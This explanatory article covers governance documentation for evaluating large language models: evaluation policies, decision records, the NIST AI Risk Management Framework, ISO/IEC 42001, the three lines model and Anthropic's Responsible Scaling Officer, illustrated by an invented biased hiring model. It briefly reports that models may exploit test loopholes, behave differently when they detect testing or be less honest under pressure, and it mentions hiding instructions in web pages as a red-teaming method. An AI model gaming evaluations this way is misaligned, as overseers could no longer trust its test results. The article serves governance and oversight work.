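# Governance documentation for LLM evaluation: roles, escalation and accountability for deployment

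## Evaluations, deployment decisions and the documents that connect them

Governance documentation for the evaluation of large language models (LLMs) consists of the written rules and records that connect tests of a model to decisions about its use. LLMs are programs trained on very large amounts of data that generate text and computer code and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Companies test these models before and after deployment, which includes use by the public, by selected customers or within the company itself. The tests produce scores, transcripts and expert opinions. People with authority then decide whether to deploy the model, to whom and with what safeguards.

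### What an evaluation is

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model". Practitioners also use the word for attacks on a model's safeguards and for the study of a model in live use.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model in two versions with different safeguards, reports tests of whether the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged that it could. Safety and bias tests check how a model handles harmful requests and whether it treats groups of people alike. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether the model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too few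 facts to settle the answer. In red teaming, testers deliberately attack the model, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it will read. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, on Anthropic's automated audit of this behavior.

Monitoring after release catches problems that earlier tests missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

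### Why a result decides nothing alone

Before acting on a result, someone has to judge whether the test was valid, whether the risk is acceptable and what to do about it. One finding in the Anthropic card shows how much can depend on validity. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it could not separate strong models) and because the targets were simulated people. That may well be right, but another reader could have taken the same score as grounds for stronger safeguards, and the disagreement could not be settled from the score alone.

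The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes exploit loopholes in a test and may behave differently when the input suggests they are being tested. A model may detect a test without mentioning it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every way a model will fail, because models are used in too many different ways.

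Even a sound evaluation result does not determine how much risk is acceptable. A program that screens job applicants can miss strong candidates or let weak ones through, and reducing one error usually increases the other. A test can measure both error rates, but which error matters more depends on what the employer wants and what applicants are owed.

Developers can also choose how to respond to evaluation results. Anthropic rated Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its strongest released models at cyber tasks, and it made Fable 5.1 generally available with filters that it knew would also block some harmless requests. Anthropic had responded to a large jump in capabilities in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, by withholding it from general release and giving a limited set of partners access for defensive security work.

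*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes justifying a deployment decision as documenting and validating the reasons for going ahead, given the results of the risk evaluation. It notes that guidance on fitting those results into a structured safety argument is still underdeveloped. Many organizations are therefore working out their own format.

### A bias finding that nobody owns

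A short case on a teaching site, *Governance in LLM Evaluation*, shows what happens when nobody writes down the reasons for a deployment decision. A chatbot company deploys a model that makes biased hiring recommendations. Regulators find that the company had tested for bias, seen the problem and dismissed it as "acceptable risk". Nobody can show who accepted the risk or by what criteria. The site names no company, so the case is best taken as an illustration. In practice, the only traces of such a decision might be a spreadsheet, a slide and people's memories of a meeting.

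The testing worked in this case. The release may even have been defensible, for example if the disparity was small and a recruiter checked every recommendation. Without a record, neither the company nor the regulator can tell whether the release was defensible or negligent.

*Responsible AI by Design*, a university lecture (Rudzicz, 2025), describes a similar finding with a different outcome. A team discovers a gender skew in a hiring model during a pilot. The model's owner pauses deployment, documents the decision, approves a fix and records a rollback plan. A committee then reviews the evidence, logs the decision and schedules a new evaluation. Pausing is the cautious choice, but the organization can answer a regulator's questions because it documented the decision, and it could also have answered them if it had documented a decision to go ahead.

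### From evaluation policy to post-release review

A finding like this one passes through five documents from test to decision and back. Organizations divide the work differently, and the division below roughly follows the one Rudzicz teaches.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation policy | Risk or compliance staff, with approval from senior management | Everyone who builds, tests or approves models | Each team picks its own tests and can drop the unwelcome ones |
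| Test plan | The head of the evaluation team | Testers, and reviewers before the tests start | Testers can decide what counts as a pass after seeing the scores |
| Evaluation report | The testers | The decision owner, risk staff, sometimes customers or regulators | The decision owner sees a score without its limits |
| Decision record | The decision owner, at the time of the decision | Risk staff, auditors, regulators, later managers | Nobody can show who accepted the risk, or why |
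| Post-release review | The team that runs the system, with the risk owner | The decision owner and the keepers of the policy | Assumptions stay in force after real use has disproved them |

The evaluation policy is the standing document that states which models need testing, for what and by whom, and what the results can trigger. A small slip in its wording can change which models pass. The specimen rule in *Governance in LLM Evaluation* requires a "<95% toxicity score" before deployment. Read literally, that would pass a model that scored 94% for toxicity. A usable policy for the hiring company would have required a bias test for any model that ranks applicants and named the person with authority to accept a bad result.

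A test plan applies the policy to one model. It fixes the test items, the wording of the prompts and the method of scoring. For a hiring model, the plan would specify which groups to compare, for which jobs, and how large a gap the test must be able to detect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science regards preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start work on the model. NIST, the US standards agency whose AI Risk Management Framework many organizations follow, has drafted a four-stage method for building tests from an organization's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

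The evaluation report covers one round of testing, with its methods, results, uncertainty and limits. Its readers often could not rerun the tests themselves. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of such reports. Published reports serve these readers poorly. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their figures diverged by more than the study's 5% cutoff about half the time. Internal reports may be fuller, but a company that relies on someone else's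 published score is often relying on a measurement that nobody has repeated.

The decision record states what the organization decided about the model, who decided it, on what evidence and over which objections. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that organizations tend to keep the evidence and the outcome but lose the step between them. Brandes's test of a good record is what a reader can do with only the record and the items it cites. The reader should be able to explain the decision, see how far it reaches, work through it again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. Ten questions follow from those uses. Brandes tries them on a dataset label, a campaign image and a change in a clinical-trial registry, but they carry over to a model release without much strain. An invented record for the hiring company might read:

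> On 3 March the product team asked to release version 2 of the hiring assistant. In testing, the model recommended women for interview 8% less often than equally qualified men (evaluation report 14). The evaluators thought this should stop the release; the product team disagreed. Ana Ruiz, head of product, decided under section 4 of the evaluation policy to release the model to three pilot customers for ninety days, with a recruiter reviewing every rejection. The decision covers only these customers and does not establish that the model is fair. It lapses if a customer switches off the human review. The test can be rerun, but Ruiz used her own judgment in deciding that the gap is tolerable for a pilot. Objections go to the chief risk officer, who can suspend the pilot.

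The decision might still be wrong or unlawful. Brandes treats that as a separate matter, because a good record lets a reviewer find the error.

When a decision is recorded matters as much as what the record contains. Brandes points out that a reader cannot tell a record written months later from a rationalization, even if it is accurate. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that the record should exist before anyone acts on the decision, and that it should include who challenged the decision beforehand and what they said. If staff log the challenge afterwards, they argue, the record shows only that someone heard the dissent, not whether it could have changed anything.

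A form can be complete and still be nearly worthless. Brandes examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, as EU law requires. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked, but a drift toward stock phrases is unsurprising in compliance forms. Automatic checks don't catch false records either, since every field can be filled with false information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns that under time pressure, and with AI systems drafting more of the paperwork, a decision owner may sign a coherent document without understanding the evidence behind it. The paper proposes making that understanding something auditors can assess.

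The post-release review compares what the organization expected with what happened. The hiring company would compare the pilot's actual recommendations with the 8% gap in the test and send the findings to whoever maintains the evaluation policy. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that, after serious harm, reviewers judge the decision rather than the outcome by checking whether the decision owner had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Otherwise managers learn to avoid every risky decision, even sensible ones, to escape blame.

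### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a standard, usually public, summary of a model's abilities and limits, training data, test results and suitable uses. A system card similarly describes a model together with its safeguards. For the most capable models, system cards have grown to book length, and they can openly report weaknesses. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists contents up to page 210, and its summary describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models".

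Model cards describe a model to outsiders and need not show who decided to release it. The contents list of that card includes a process for assessing severe risks but no section on the release decision. The earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview had a section called "Release decision process", so the format allows one. A company may also keep a full decision record in private, so the lack of a section in the card doesn't prove that no record exists. Brandes treats model cards as material that a decision record can cite. The hiring company could have published an excellent card that included the bias score and still have had no answer for the regulator.

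### Who builds, who deploys, and use behind closed doors

A developer builds a model, and a deployer uses one in a product or workplace; Anthropic does both. A university that runs a student help desk on an open-source model, one of Rudzicz's worked examples, is only a deployer. The developer's test results do not fully apply to such an organization. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own claude.ai site, the site's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. A deployer that writes different instructions has, in practice, a different system to test.

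Deployment can also be internal, meaning that a company uses its own model, often before or without releasing it publicly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that the term "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release. Some researchers reserve "internal deployment" for models that nobody outside the company can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead include any model that helps the company write training code, generate training data or evaluate other models, even if customers can buy it too. They cite Anthropic's statement that its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of the model's development. A flawed model used in these ways could damage safety research or the training of its successors before anyone meets to discuss its release. An organization that records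 only its public launches will therefore miss some of its most consequential deployment decisions.

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These set out how the company will test for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it will do if a model shows them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, sixteen firms promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by December 2025. A safety framework can serve as the evaluation policy for severe risks, but it seldom covers problems like bias in a hiring model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria,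 many of them from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores, which measure written commitments, not practice, ranged from 8% to 34%. Most of the frameworks left major steps such as pausing development to the company's discretion, and did not make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

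## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks organizations to document

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a general guide to managing AI risks. Organizations can use it for problems that safety frameworks seldom cover, such as bias in a hiring model.

### A voluntary framework with four functions

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023, according to the project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Congress had directed this work in a 2020 law. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and intended for organizations of all sizes and in all sectors.

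NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. For the invented hiring company, Govern means setting standing rules, including who may approve a model. Map means working out where customers will use the model and whom it could harm. Measure means testing for those harms, and Manage means deciding what to do about the results, including whether to release the model. NIST expects organizations to return to each function as a system and its uses change.

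The four functions are divided into 72 subcategories, each of which briefly describes a desired outcome. Some, such as Govern 2.1 on roles, explicitly call for documentation, while others, such as Govern 2.3 on executive responsibility, give only the outcome. NIST prescribes no forms, says that the actions are not a checklist, and lets organizations choose which subcategories to apply. The documents in the tables below are therefore one reasonable way to satisfy each item. The entries are invented and continue the case of Ana Ruiz, the head of product, who released the hiring model with the 8% gap as a pilot.

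### Govern: the standing rules

Govern 1 covers policy and risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk an organization has said it will accept. Govern 2 covers people and their authority. The other rows cover human oversight, communication about risk, and suppliers.

| Subcategory | Document | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3: Match the effort spent on risk to the organization's risk tolerance | Risk tolerance statement | We have a low tolerance for bias. | A gap above 4% between equally qualified men and women blocks general release. The head of product may approve a pilot with human review and must record why. |
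| 1.4: Manage risk through transparent policies and controls | Evaluation policy | Teams test models as appropriate. | The evaluation team tests every model that ranks applicants before each release and after any change to the model or its instructions. |
| 1.5: Plan monitoring and periodic review, with roles and frequency | Review schedule | We review our models regularly. | The operations lead compares live recommendations with the test results each month. The risk office reviews this policy every January. |
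| 1.6: Keep an inventory of AI systems | Model inventory | Hiring assistant: live. | Hiring assistant, version 2. Three pilot customers. Owner: Ana Ruiz. Last test: 20 February. Approval expires: 1 June. |
| 2.1: Document roles and lines of communication | Responsibility chart | Everyone is responsible for safe AI. | The head of evaluation sends each report to the head of product and the chief risk officer on the same day. The product team cannot edit it. |
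| 2.2: Train staff and partners for their duties | Training record | All staff completed AI awareness training. | On 12 January Ana Ruiz completed training on bias tests and correctly explained the error ranges in two sample reports. |
| 2.3: Executives take responsibility for risk decisions | Signed delegation of authority | Leadership supports responsible AI. | The chief executive delegates release decisions on hiring products to the head of product and answers to the board for them. |
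| 3.2: Define human roles in overseeing AI | Oversight procedure | A human stays in the loop. | A recruiter reads every application the model rejects and can reverse the rejection before the applicant hears of it. |
| 4.2: Document and communicate risks and impacts | Impact assessment | The tool may affect some users. | If the model recommends 25% of men, an 8% gap would cost 2,500 equally qualified women about 50 interviews. |
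| 4.3: Enable testing, incident identification and information sharing | Incident procedure | Tell your manager about problems. | Any employee can file an incident. The risk office replies within one working day and can suspend the tool. |
| 6.1: Address risks from third parties | Supplier file | Our supplier follows best practice. | The supplier did not test the ranking of applicants, so we ran our own bias test on its model. |
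| 6.2: Plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems | Contingency plan | We will contact the supplier. | If the supplier's model fails, the operations lead switches off the ranking and recruiters read all applications. |

A risk tolerance statement needs a scale for rating risks. NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the Playbook that accompanies the framework, describes a typical method, which is to multiply an impact's estimated severity by its estimated likelihood and place the score on a scale such as red, amber and green. If the hiring company rates both from 1 to 5, lost interviews might get 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which gives 12 out of a possible 25. The method is quick and lets managers compare very different systems. But it gives the same score of 5 to a trivial fault that is almost certain and a disaster that is very unlikely. A company that uses such scores should have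 a separate rule for the worst impacts, whatever their likelihood.

The other documents in the table depend on the inventory, because an organization can't review a model it hasn't listed. NIST prefers an inventory of all models, with high-risk ones as the minimum. A full inventory would also include internal deployments.

### Measure and Manage: from test to incident

Organizations document their risk limit under Govern 1.3 and the evidence to compare with it under the Measure subcategories. Under Manage, they document the resulting decision, the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) and what happens once the system is in use.

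| Subcategory | Document | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.3: Involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers | Reviewer's statement | The team double-checked the results. | Two analysts who had no part in building the model rescored 200 applications and disagreed with the first score on six. |
| Measure 2.1: Document test sets, metrics and tools | Test plan | We used a standard bias test. | We will use 20,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, with the instructions that customers will use. |
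| Measure 2.3: Measure performance in conditions like those of deployment | Evaluation report, methods | The model scored 91%. | The test used real job advertisements from the three pilot customers. |
| Measure 2.5: Show that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results generalize | Evaluation report, limits | Results may vary. | All the jobs were office jobs advertised in English. The test tells us nothing about nursing or warehouse work. |
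| Measure 2.6: Show that the system is safe, stays within the risk tolerance and can fail safely | Evaluation report, safety | The risk is acceptable. | The gap exceeds the 4% limit for general release. In 50 trials with unreadable files, the tool passed all 50 to a recruiter unranked. |
| Measure 2.11: Evaluate fairness and bias | Evaluation report, results | We saw some disparity. | The model recommended 25% of men and 23% of women, a relative gap of 8% (95% interval: 5% to 11%). |
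| Manage 1.1: Determine whether development or deployment should proceed | Decision record | Approved at the March product meeting. | On 3 March Ana Ruiz approved a ninety-day pilot over the evaluators' objection. General release remains blocked. |
| Manage 1.4: Document residual risks to customers and end users | Residual risk statement | Minor bias risk remains. | Recruiters will miss some wrongful rejections, and we do not yet know how many. Risk owner: the operations lead. |
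| Manage 4.1: Carry out monitoring plans, including appeals and incident response | Monitoring plan | We will monitor performance. | A monthly gap above 10% suspends the pilot. Rejected applicants can ask for a second human review. |
| Manage 4.3: Track incidents and communicate them to those affected | Incident report | Issue resolved. | On 9 April a customer switched off human review. We cut its access that day, and it reopened 112 rejections and told the applicants. |

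Measure 2.6 is the closest thing in the framework to a pass mark. Under it, an organization should show that a system's residual risk does not exceed the organization's risk tolerance. But the organization sets that tolerance itself, and could do so after seeing the test results. A result of 8% blocks general release if the hiring company has already written down its 4% limit, but managers who choose the limit after seeing the score can choose 10%. NIST asks organizations to document their tolerances, in Map 1.5, but does not ask them to do so before testing. Dating the statement and having the testers cite it in the test plan would make a late change visible.

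### What the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile add

The Playbook gives suggested actions for each subcategory, along with questions an organization can answer in writing. Like the framework, it is voluntary. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the privacy organization EPIC, lists 102 of the Playbook's suggestions for the Govern function in five groups. A small deployer is unlikely to follow them all, so it makes sense to start with those that connect a test to a decision.

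One practice is to put different managers in charge of building a system and testing it. NIST notes that in some organizations the testers report through the risk staff or directly to executives, which may help counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon work that has already cost a lot. Another is to define how staff can raise concerns with more senior people. The Playbook also includes a question about who receives complaints that a system no longer meets the organization's standards, and whether that person can change, limit or stop its use. Answering it would expose many empty policies. For example, an organization that names only a shared mailbox has not given anyone the authority to act on the complaints it collects.

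The list that Winters and Fergusson compiled includes policies for approval, conditional approval and disapproval. Conditional approval is worth writing into a policy because many real decisions are conditional, including the one on Ruiz's pilot. Where a policy allows only yes or no, managers tend to record a "yes" and leave the conditions in an email. The list also includes procedures for documenting the response to incidents, plans that cover suppliers' systems, and protection for insiders who report serious problems.

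The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST released on 26 July 2024, adapts the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It comes closer than the Core to describing a release gate. It suggests that organizations set their own minimum performance thresholds and review them as part of the go/no-go approval for moving a model to its next stage. It also suggests a plan for halting development or deployment if a system poses an unacceptable risk.

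The profile acknowledges that testing before deployment has weaknesses. For example, a model that passes a professional licensing exam written for people may still be unreliable in that profession. For incidents, the profile suggests agreeing in advance on the minimum contents of a report, such as who reported the event, when it happened and whom it affected. It also suggests reviewing the response afterwards to find gaps in the procedure.

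### What the software industry asked for

The Core names no job titles and sets no numerical limits. Its only guidance on timing is that organizations should test systems before deployment and regularly during operation. It mentions a "go/no-go decision" once, in the introduction to Map, as an initial choice about whether to design, develop or deploy a system, which an organization could make before running any tests. Manage 1.1, which begins "A determination is made", covers the decision that follows the tests but does not specify who makes it.

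Some of this vagueness remained even though BSA, a trade group for software companies, had asked NIST for more detail. BSA compared NIST's initial draft with its own guidance and marked what was missing. It asked for a reference to clear escalation paths, the written routes by which a finding passes to people with more authority. It also wanted executives to approve governance policies and take part in go/no-go decisions on high-risk systems.

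The Playbook lists escalation paths as a suggested action under Govern 2.2, but the Core does not include them. BSA had asked NIST to add them to Govern 2.2 itself, which NIST kept as an item about training. The comments alone cannot show whether BSA's request led NIST to include them in the Playbook.

NIST changed the executive role less than BSA wanted. In the draft that BSA quoted, executives consider decisions to develop and deploy AI systems "ultimately" their own responsibility. In the final Govern 2.3, leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment". Taking responsibility is firmer than considering oneself responsible, but the final wording covers only decisions about risks, rather than all development and deployment decisions. It still does not say that an executive must approve a policy or decide on a release.

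BSA also wanted Govern 2's accountability structures to include independent review. The final Core puts it in Measure 1.3 instead, which calls for independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers. This provides an independent opinion on the tests but doesn't give the assessors a say in whether the system is released.

In a fourth request, BSA asked NIST to make clear that organizations should document why they considered a risk acceptable. In the final Manage 1.3, NIST asks them to document their responses to high-priority risks and lists acceptance as one option, but does not ask for the reasons. The company that dismissed its bias finding as "acceptable risk" could therefore write "accepted" beside the finding and meet the wording of that item.

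NIST did move toward BSA's position on a different point. BSA had objected that one category in Map covered only risks and harms, and proposed the word "impacts" to include benefits. The final Map 5 refers to impacts, and Map 5.1 covers both beneficial and harmful ones.

### Is the flexibility a strength?

Organizations differ too much for one set of limits to suit them all. An 8% gap is serious in a tool that helps decide who gets an interview, but may be tolerable in one that suggests recipes. Fixed limits also become outdated, because a pass mark on a particular test means little once every new model passes it. Small organizations would find rigid staffing rules hard to meet, and the Playbook acknowledges that a traditional three lines model, with separate teams to run systems, manage risk and audit both, may be impractical for them.

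Specialist regulators can also add detail that a general guide cannot provide. OCC (2026), a framework from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, describes how bank examiners should evaluate banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions and fraud detection. It has separate components for testing, documentation and independent challenge, and an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers.

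The framework's flexible wording also allows bad practice. Most of the weak entries in the tables could pass as attempts to satisfy their subcategories. An organization may also skip the awkward subcategories and still say that it uses the framework. Two companies can both truthfully say they use it even if only one has someone who can stop a release, so a customer or regulator learns very little from the claim.

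The case for flexibility is convincing for numerical limits and job titles but much weaker for the basic elements of a decision. Any organization can name a decision owner (the identifiable person who has authority over a deployment decision and answers for it), set its risk tolerance before testing and give reasons for accepting a risk. A two-person startup could do all three on one page. NIST could have asked for these elements without favoring any sector or size of company. Since it did not, an organization that adopts the framework should add them to its own evaluation policy.

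### Comparison with ISO/IEC 42001

NIST offers no certificate for the AI RMF. An organization that wants certification can have an independent body audit its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for that system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organization controls its use of AI.

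Both the NIST framework and the ISO standard call for assigned responsibilities, risk assessment and continual improvement. The ISO standard also requires the organization to carry out internal audits and list the controls it has chosen, with reasons for each inclusion or exclusion. That makes it harder to drop an inconvenient control quietly. But the certificate applies to the management system, and the standard sets no maximum bias score, so a certified company can still release a biased model. A buyer should therefore ask for the evaluation report and the decision record as well as the certificate.

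### Revision and new guidance in 2025 and 2026

NIST had not published a revised framework by early December 2026. According to NIST, the government's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 required the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST says on its website that the revision is in progress and that the Playbook will follow.

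Those instructions don't affect most of the items on testing and approval, but they could affect how the items are organized. Govern 3.2, on human oversight, is in a category about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST deletes or renames that category, the numbering may change. An evaluation policy that cites the framework should therefore give the version and quote each subcategory's wording as well as its number.

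In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some agencies still used the old term, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated the day after the announcement, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name. In the titles of newer documents, "SI" covers ordinary AI systems and does not imply that a system surpasses human abilities.

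Besides its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST has published a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. In July 2026, NIST also announced a program that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

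Guidance on incidents has become more specific. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents to set severity criteria for incidents and near-misses, run drills, and prepare to notify the government and affected parties. This guidance is also voluntary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), written after a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the remaining tasks.

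## Who owns evaluation policy and who carries out the tests

NIST's framework doesn't specify job titles, but an organization that tests language models needs people in five roles. The table shows who fills each role at the fictional hiring company.

| Role | Duty | At the hiring company | Who should not hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy owner | Maintains the evaluation policy and proposes changes | Chief risk officer | Anyone who could rewrite a rule so that their own model passes |
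| Evaluation team | Designs and runs the tests and writes the report | Head of evaluation and staff | The people who built the model |
| Risk owner | Manages one particular risk over time, including after release | Operations lead, for wrongful rejections that recruiters miss | Anyone without the power to change how the system runs |
| Reviewer | Looks for errors in the tests and in the conclusions drawn from them | An analyst who had no part in building or testing the model | The testers or the decision owner |
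| Decision owner | Decides on deployment and answers for the decision | Ana Ruiz, head of product | The testers or the reviewer |

### Which roles one person can combine

These are duties rather than jobs, so one person can take on several. The risk owner can also be the decision owner, which has some merit because a manager who accepts a risk then has to deal with the consequences. The policy owner can act as reviewer, as long as someone else occasionally checks the policy.

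Other combinations of roles remove the checks that separate roles provide. Testers who review their own work tend to repeat their mistakes. If they forgot that customers write their own instructions for the model, they will probably forget again when they review the test. A decision owner who also runs the tests can rerun them until the model passes. One who is also the only reviewer can dismiss a doubt without anyone else hearing it. A decision owner who controls the policy can loosen a limit that the model has failed, unless someone else has to approve the change.

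Ruiz's position is awkward because she manages the team that built the model and also settled its disagreement with the evaluators. That is tolerable for a short pilot that the chief risk officer can suspend, but the chief executive should decide when the release is one the company could not easily reverse.

In a two-person startup, the founders have to combine roles. One could build the model and decide on its release while the other owns the policy and runs the tests. They would still need a reviewer, which might mean paying an outsider for a day's work before any release that could seriously harm someone.

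### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies already divide such duties with the three lines model. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could use it. Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the mid-sized AI labs used the model.

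The first line builds the product and manages its risks. Schuett would give the lowest level of responsibility to the manager in charge of each AI product at a large technology company, and to the senior researcher leading the project at a research lab. Managers of broader areas would rank above them, with an executive such as the chief technology officer at the top. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility among several executives, because each would then feel less responsible. First-line managers identify risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, reduce them, and report the results to the board.

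The second line supports and challenges the first. It typically consists of risk management staff and the legal and compliance team, who draft policies, train colleagues, give expert advice and check whether the first line's methods work. The chief risk officer is accountable for the whole process.

The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports directly to the board. Its auditors assess the work of the other two lines, and might, for example, hire a red team to check whether the earlier testers missed a risk. Outside directors work part-time and would otherwise depend on what the executives tell them, so they need someone inside the company who does not answer to those executives. Research labs usually had no internal auditors when Schuett wrote, and would have had to create a team or give the job to at least one person.

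The risk owner and the decision owner belong in the first line of defense, and the policy owner and the reviewer belong in the second. Evaluators could work in any of the three lines, since Schuett gives risk assessment to the first line but also lets auditors bring in red teams. Which line they work in matters less than whether the product team can edit their findings or set their pay.

### Criticisms of the model

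Extra lines of defense can duplicate work. Schuett accepts that this may waste money, but would rather companies check too much than leave a gap where the harm could be catastrophic.

The model can also create a false sense of security. Schuett quotes the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A tester may let a doubtful result through because a reviewer will look at it, while the reviewer assumes the tester was careful. Schuett answers that dividing duties systematically can expose such gaps, for instance where two teams each thought the other was handling a risk. This only works if someone writes down the division and names one person for each task.

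The boundaries between the lines are often unclear. Schuett places a legal team in the second line when it only advises and in the first when it can make decisions. Technical safety and ethics teams could do second-line work, but their members rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and Schuett suggests that companies should generally not assign that work to them. Companies may find this advice hard to follow, since those teams may include the only people who understand the tests well enough to challenge them.

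Another problem is information. Second-line staff may not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

Schuett thinks these faults deserve serious attention from companies but do not discredit the model as a whole. This seems reasonable, though Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. A small study of multinationals in Germany gives some support for internal audit on its own. Managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but perceived risk can fall when actual risk does not. The best reason to use the model is that it makes a company ask who will challenge each decision, though a company can ask that without adopting the whole structure.

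### Does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide or challenge?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does not fit neatly into any of the lines. Anthropic committed to appointing one in the first version of its safety framework, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the officer proposes updates to the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, oversees the policy's implementation, handles reports of noncompliance, and makes judgment calls about what the policy means.

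Most of these duties suit a policy owner or a second-line reviewer, but approving deployments does not. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. By the test that Schuett applies to legal teams, this power puts the officer in the first line.

Requiring the officer's signature gives the officer an effective way to challenge the chief executive, who can ignore an adviser but not someone whose approval is necessary. However, it leaves open who challenges the officer. The officer can interpret an unclear rule, approve a model under that interpretation, and then receive a complaint that the company broke the rule.

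Anthropic has several checks on the officer. The officer cannot change the policy without the board's approval. Staff can report noncompliance to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and if a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient is a board member. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

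The outsiders who comment on Anthropic's risk reports (its periodic assessments of severe risks) come closest to the reviewer's role. Neither they nor anyone above them in their own organization may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. Anthropic also excludes teams that get all their revenue from it and similar companies. The policy requires a full outside review only in some circumstances, so the internal feedback that Anthropic collects on every risk report may be the only challenge some reports get before approval.

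The joint decision creates a smaller problem, because the approval procedure has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. Presumably either can block a release, but if they approve one that goes badly, each can blame the other.

### A responsibility chart for one release

A responsibility chart helps to prevent this. Each row is a task, each column is a person, and the letters show what that person does:

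- R, responsible: does the work.
- A, accountable: answers for the result and has the final say on it.
- C, consulted: gives an opinion before the work is complete.
- I, informed: hears about the result.

Several people can be responsible for a task, but only one should be accountable. This chart covers the pilot of the hiring assistant.

| Task | Head of product | Head of evaluation | Chief risk officer | Operations lead | Reviewer |
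|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determine which policy rules apply | C | C | A, R | I | C |
| Write the test plan | C | A, R | C | C | C |
| Run the tests and write the report | I | A, R | I | I | I |
| Check the results and write up objections | I | C | I | I | A, R |
| Decide on the pilot | A, R | C | C | C | C |
| Monitor the pilot | I | C | I | A, R | I |
| Suspend the pilot if necessary | I | C | A | R | I |

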